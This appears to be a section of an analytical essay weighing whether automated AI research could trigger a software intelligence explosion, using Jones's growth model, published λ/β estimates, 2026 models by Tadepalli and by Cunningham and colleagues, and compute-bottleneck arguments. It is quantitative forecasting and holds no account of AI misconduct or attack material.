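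More recent arguments rely on automating AI research as a whole. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts from AI systems that can do every task in AI research. It defines software progress as all progress that doesn't come from more or better hardware, including progress in network designs, training methods, data, and the programs built around a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks under what conditions progress would keep accelerating if the number of people and the amount of computation stayed fixed. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* asks nearly the same question, but lets AI take over research tasks gradually.

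Theorems have no special role in any of these recent models. A low share of past progress from theory is therefore a strong argument against an explosion driven by automated theorists alone, but hardly an argument against one driven by automated AI research.

### When growth accelerates

The recent authors all build on a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Leaving out a constant, it is:

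dA/dt = A^(1−β) × L^λ

- A is the software level, here the amount of research work that AI can do per unit of computation. Doubling A is like doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips.
- t is time, so dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- L is research effort, whether it comes from people or from AI.
- λ (lambda) shows how much extra effort helps. Doubling L multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.
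- β (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. Doubling A divides the growth rate by 2^β if effort stays the same.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate g:

g = L^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of human researchers, L stays constant while A rises, so growth slows down whenever β is positive. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Effort is then L = cA, where c is the amount of computation, and the growth rate becomes:

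g = c^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is smaller than β, growth slows as A rises. If they are equal, growth is steady. If λ is larger, a higher A makes A grow faster still. Solving the equation for that case, with a starting level A₀ and a starting growth rate g₀, gives:

A = A₀ / [1 − (λ − β) × g₀ × t]^(1/(λ − β))

The bracket shrinks to zero and A becomes infinite when t = 1/[(λ − β) × g₀]. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and software at first doubles every month, this takes about 14 months. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before then, but A could already be very high when it does.

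With λ at 0.4, the growth rate halves over the same 14 months, but software still improves about 1,000-fold. A "fizzle" in this model can therefore involve very fast progress if it starts fast.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the same threshold with an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If every doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the total never exceeds 8 months, even with unlimited doublings. Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it needs more. In the equation, with λ at 1, the two examples have λ/β ratios of 0.63 and 1.71.

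### Estimates of λ/β

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but the ratio is easier to estimate. If software grows at a steady rate while research effort also grows, L^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. This means that λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, so:

λ/β = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

A ratio of 1 means that efficiency doubles each time effort doubles. The best historical data come from the chess engine Stockfish, which Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho analysed in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that they converted each version's gain in rating points into an equivalent gain in computation. They measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

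*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden) and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill) give estimates for AI. Tadepalli collected the published figures and added his own.

| Source | Data | Estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Stockfish chess engine | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | none given | 1–4 |
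| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the computation needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The estimates cluster around the threshold, and most of their ranges include it. By comparison, Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, so software research has probably had higher returns than research in general.

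These estimates are weaker than they look in the table. Erdil and his co-authors also got median estimates above 1 for logic solvers, linear programming, image recognition and reinforcement learning, but each is based on one average rate of progress and a count of people publishing in the field. The logic solver estimate uses results from the Time Leap Challenge, in which some of the old solvers gave wrong answers. The linear programming estimate uses Koch and colleagues' comparison, in which part of the gain came from using eight processor cores instead of one.

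A different problem with the chess estimate is that Stockfish's test games run on a clock, so a better engine doesn't finish them faster. The estimate therefore reflects the returns to extra testing more than the returns to extra thinking, and testing takes computation.

For language models, the result depends mostly on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives a ratio of 1. They also list much lower and higher estimates of efficiency growth. The ratio falls to 0.37 at 1.5-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, and rises to 2.1 at 10-fold a year, Epoch AI's guess for all training combined.

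Ho and Whitfill themselves consider the data weak and the models misspecified, and they call for experiments to settle the matter. This seems right, since another regression on the same few growth rates could hardly narrow a range from 0.37 to 2.1.

### Two models from 2026

Tadepalli objects to treating many weak researchers as equal to one good one. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does per unit of computation on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

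An intelligence explosion then needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli measures capability by the length of software task that AI can complete, using METR's data. He estimates that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. On his central estimates, returns to capability are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, and returns to efficiency are 1.07. When he varied all the inputs over plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases.

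Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The figure depends heavily on one poorly measured number, the growth rate of efficiency. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three responses: how much efficiency rises with research effort, how much capability rises with efficiency, and how much research effort rises with capability. For an intelligence explosion, the product must exceed 1. They put the first at about 1 and the second at 6.5, measuring capability on an Epoch AI index. The third must then be at least 0.15, so one more point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%.

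Their rough estimate of the actual figure is a 9% productivity gain for each point of model improvement. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI, and the company's models had improved by about 16 points since coding agents arrived in early 2025. A gain of 9% per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true figure even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they also believe the effect per point is rising. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, the figure would be 19%, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore much better evidence about 2025 than about the end of 2026.

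### What a small theory share implies

If AI made theoretical research 100 times faster and changed nothing else, the effect on total progress would depend on how theory and engineering combine.

If their contributions simply add up, and theory has supplied 10% of progress on a logarithmic scale, the new speed is

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 = 10.9

times the old one. Ten years of progress would take 11 months.

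But suppose instead that every improvement has to go through a sequence of steps. Someone has the idea and proves it, someone else programs it, and a team tests it on a large model. If theory takes up 10% of the time, the new total is

0.1/100 + 0.9 = 0.901

of the old time, so progress is only 1.11 times faster. Even if theory took no time at all, the speedup could not exceed 1/0.9, which is also 1.11.

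The 10% is a share of progress in one calculation and a share of time in the other, and these shares can differ. If the figure were 1% instead, the results would be 1.99 and 1.01.

Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Economists describe them with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. A standard formula for the total speedup is:

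speedup = [0.1 × 100^ρ + 0.9]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

| How easily theory replaces engineering | σ | Speedup from 100 times as much theory |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | infinite | 10.9× |
| Easily | 2 | 3.6× |
| Moderately | 1 | 1.6× |
| With difficulty | 0.61 | 1.17× |
| As in the sequence of steps | 0.5 | 1.11× |

At σ = 1, the formula becomes 100^0.1. Tadepalli's central value for σ, which measures how well one research task can replace another, is 0.61, taken from economic models of AI. Nobody has measured σ for theory and engineering.

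The record suggests that theory and engineering mostly depend on each other, as cutting planes needed better simplex programs and the number field sieve needed extensive tuning. Some theoretical improvements, like Kadane's algorithm, take almost no engineering, but these are more typical of textbook problems than of training language models.

The 10.9-fold speedup looks too high even if theory can replace engineering. If algorithms normally improve 3-fold a year, that speedup would make them about 160,000 times better within a year, almost entirely through theorems. Theorists would have to find a century's worth of equally useful results every year. If 100 times as much theoretical effort produced only 10 times as many useful results, the speedup would fall from 10.9-fold to 1.9-fold.

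An intelligence explosion needs progress to keep accelerating, but the speedups of 10.9 and 1.11 are both one-time changes. In the sequence of steps, theory alone can't keep progress accelerating, because the total speedup never exceeds 1.11, however good the automated theorists become.

If the contributions of theory and engineering are additive, an explosion remains possible, but theory would then supply 92% of all progress (10 out of 10.9). Whether the explosion continued would depend on whether theory's λ exceeds its β. We can't tell from the estimates in the table, because they come from fields where engineering produced most of the progress. The counts of published theorems are a little more informative. They suggest steeply diminishing returns, because improvements became much rarer after the 1970s even though computer science had far more researchers.

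A small theory share could still matter if the feedback is close to the threshold of 1. Tadepalli calculates that, at his central estimate of 1.07, lowering the returns to efficiency by about 6% would prevent an explosion. If theory supplied 10% of efficiency growth, removing it would lower the ratio to 0.96. However, the range of 0.45 to 2.52 is too wide to establish that the true value is so close to 1.

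### AI that automates engineering too

The ceiling of 1.11 no longer applies if AI also speeds up the other steps. Suppose theory becomes 100 times faster and everything else 5 times faster. The total time falls to 0.001 + 0.18 = 0.181 of what it was, a speedup of 5.5. Speeding up only the other steps would already give a speedup of 3.6.

If most past progress came from heuristics, tuning and code, AI doesn't need great theorems to repeat it. This is the strongest reason a low theory share offers little reassurance about an explosion in general. AI agents have already cut the cost of factoring records roughly tenfold and sped up the code that trains Google's models. They are also getting better at deciding what to try. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which one of its models made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up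 from 50% for its 2025 models.

Eth and Davidson add that there would be a huge number of automated researchers. They estimated in early 2025 that the computing power needed to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, and the number grows as models get larger. They concede that the first systems able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies might at first do the work of only a few thousand people.

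The weakness of engineering gains is that many have low ceilings, such as a chip's peak speed. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a rapid improvement in one part of a system can stall. If training depends on two processes whose costs add up, total efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. If the two parts cost the same at the start and AI makes the second one a million times cheaper, the total cost falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", and they expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check. Speeding up existing code is cheap to check, while finding a better network design is expensive. Since a new network design produced most of the reconstructed gain in language models, growth spurts seem quite likely.

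### Computation for experiments

Someone has to train a model to find out whether a new design works. If progress requires such experiments, a fixed stock of chips limits it no matter how many automated researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how this changes the condition for an explosion. Here σ measures how easily thinking can replace computation for experiments:

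- If σ is above 1, the condition is still λ > β.
- If σ equals 1, it becomes (1 − γ) × λ > β, where γ is the weight of computation in research. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.5 and γ at one half, the left side is only 0.3, and growth slows down.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, which means that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and the companies used more of it per employee. If the companies shifted strongly towards computation as it got cheaper, then computation is a good substitute for researchers. This comparison gave a σ of 2.58, which would leave an explosion possible.

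Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close to the size of the best current models instead of raw computation. Such experiments have become more expensive, because the best models have grown faster than computation has become cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

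We can't tell from the data which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computation at most companies, so they assumed it was always one third of the computation used for training. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. The one-third figure came from a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of the computation for research and development and final training runs used only 10%. The ratio of research to training computation is 27 times higher in the later estimate, though the two sources may define research differently. Whitfill and Wu are also co-authors of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

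Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. This is true if the experiments stay the same size. But as Whitfill and Wu point out in a footnote, it isn't true if researchers need to test ideas on models close to the best available, because companies will use the same efficiency gains to make their best models larger.

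A better reply is that good researchers learn more from small experiments. If a team can predict how a method will work in a full-sized model from a run one-thousandth the size, it can do 1,000 times as many experiments with the same computation. This is harder in language models because some gains depend on scale. For example, a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM is much smaller in small models. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that such gains require continued investment in computation, which a software-only explosion rules out by definition. Epoch AI raises a similar doubt about its own estimates, because algorithmic gains may depend on hardware gains, as Hanson suggested.

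This bottleneck affects theory less than any other part of AI research, because checking a proof doesn't require training a model. Theory can even replace experiments. For example, the rules for hyperparameter transfer let researchers avoid tuning a huge model directly. If automated theorists could predict how well a new network design would scale before anyone trained it, σ for theory and engineering might be much higher than the record suggests. That seems the most promising way for theory to lead to an intelligence explosion, but it is still only a possibility, and hyperparameter transfer is the one good example so far.

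### A stock of unused theory

AI could also speed up algorithms without discovering anything, by using published results that people have ignored. CPLEX's tenfold gain in 1998 came from using such results. An AI that has read the whole literature and can program every promising idea might find similar backlogs in many fields.

A tenfold gain in AI efficiency would be worth about two years of progress at threefold a year. In the growth model, it would raise A but leave λ and β unchanged, so it couldn't turn a fizzle into an explosion. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the growth rate after the jump would be 26% higher. With λ at 0.4 and the same β, it would be 21% lower, because the easier gains would already be gone.

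The backlog of unapplied theory is probably smaller in AI than it was in integer programming. AI companies spend so much on training that they have had a strong reason to look for useful theory, while solver developers in the 1980s were a small group with little competition. But the 1992 identity behind today's reasoning models shows that useful theory can wait for decades in AI too.

### Whether the past is a good guide

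Yudkowsky would object to much of this reasoning because all the historical data come from a time when human researchers stayed about equally intelligent. He uses a reactor to show how a trend can mislead. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. If a small fraction of the neutrons had not been released with a delay, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Enrico Fermi could operate the reactor safely because he understood the physics, but someone extrapolating from the earlier curve would have had no warning.

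The objection applies well to theory. Human theorists have been few, have mostly chosen problems for their mathematical interest, and have rarely refined a result until its leading constant was small. A low average return from their work is weak evidence of what a million automated theorists could achieve if they worked on faster training methods.

But past averages could also overstate future gains from theory. Theorists have presumably worked on the most promising questions first, so the millionth automated theorist may have much less to find than the first thousand human ones did. The theorems AI produced in autumn 2026 were an early test of what plentiful theory can do. They have brought no large practical speedup so far, but few of them were about training AI.

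### Proved limits

Proved lower bounds rule out some gains, however good the theorists are. By Liu's generous count, most textbook algorithm families already match their lower bounds to within a constant factor.

These limits apply to exactly defined problems. Training a language model isn't one, since developers may change the network, the data or the goal. Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the computation needed to reach a given ability. There must be some limit, because a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs. Davidson and Houlden include such a limit in their model by making returns fall as software approaches it.

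A limit of this kind restricts the size of an explosion more than its likelihood. In Eth and Davidson's example with λ/β at 3 and a first doubling that takes one month, each later doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so software would become 1,000 times more efficient in about 80 days. Even if progress stopped then, most of the explosion's practical consequences would still follow.
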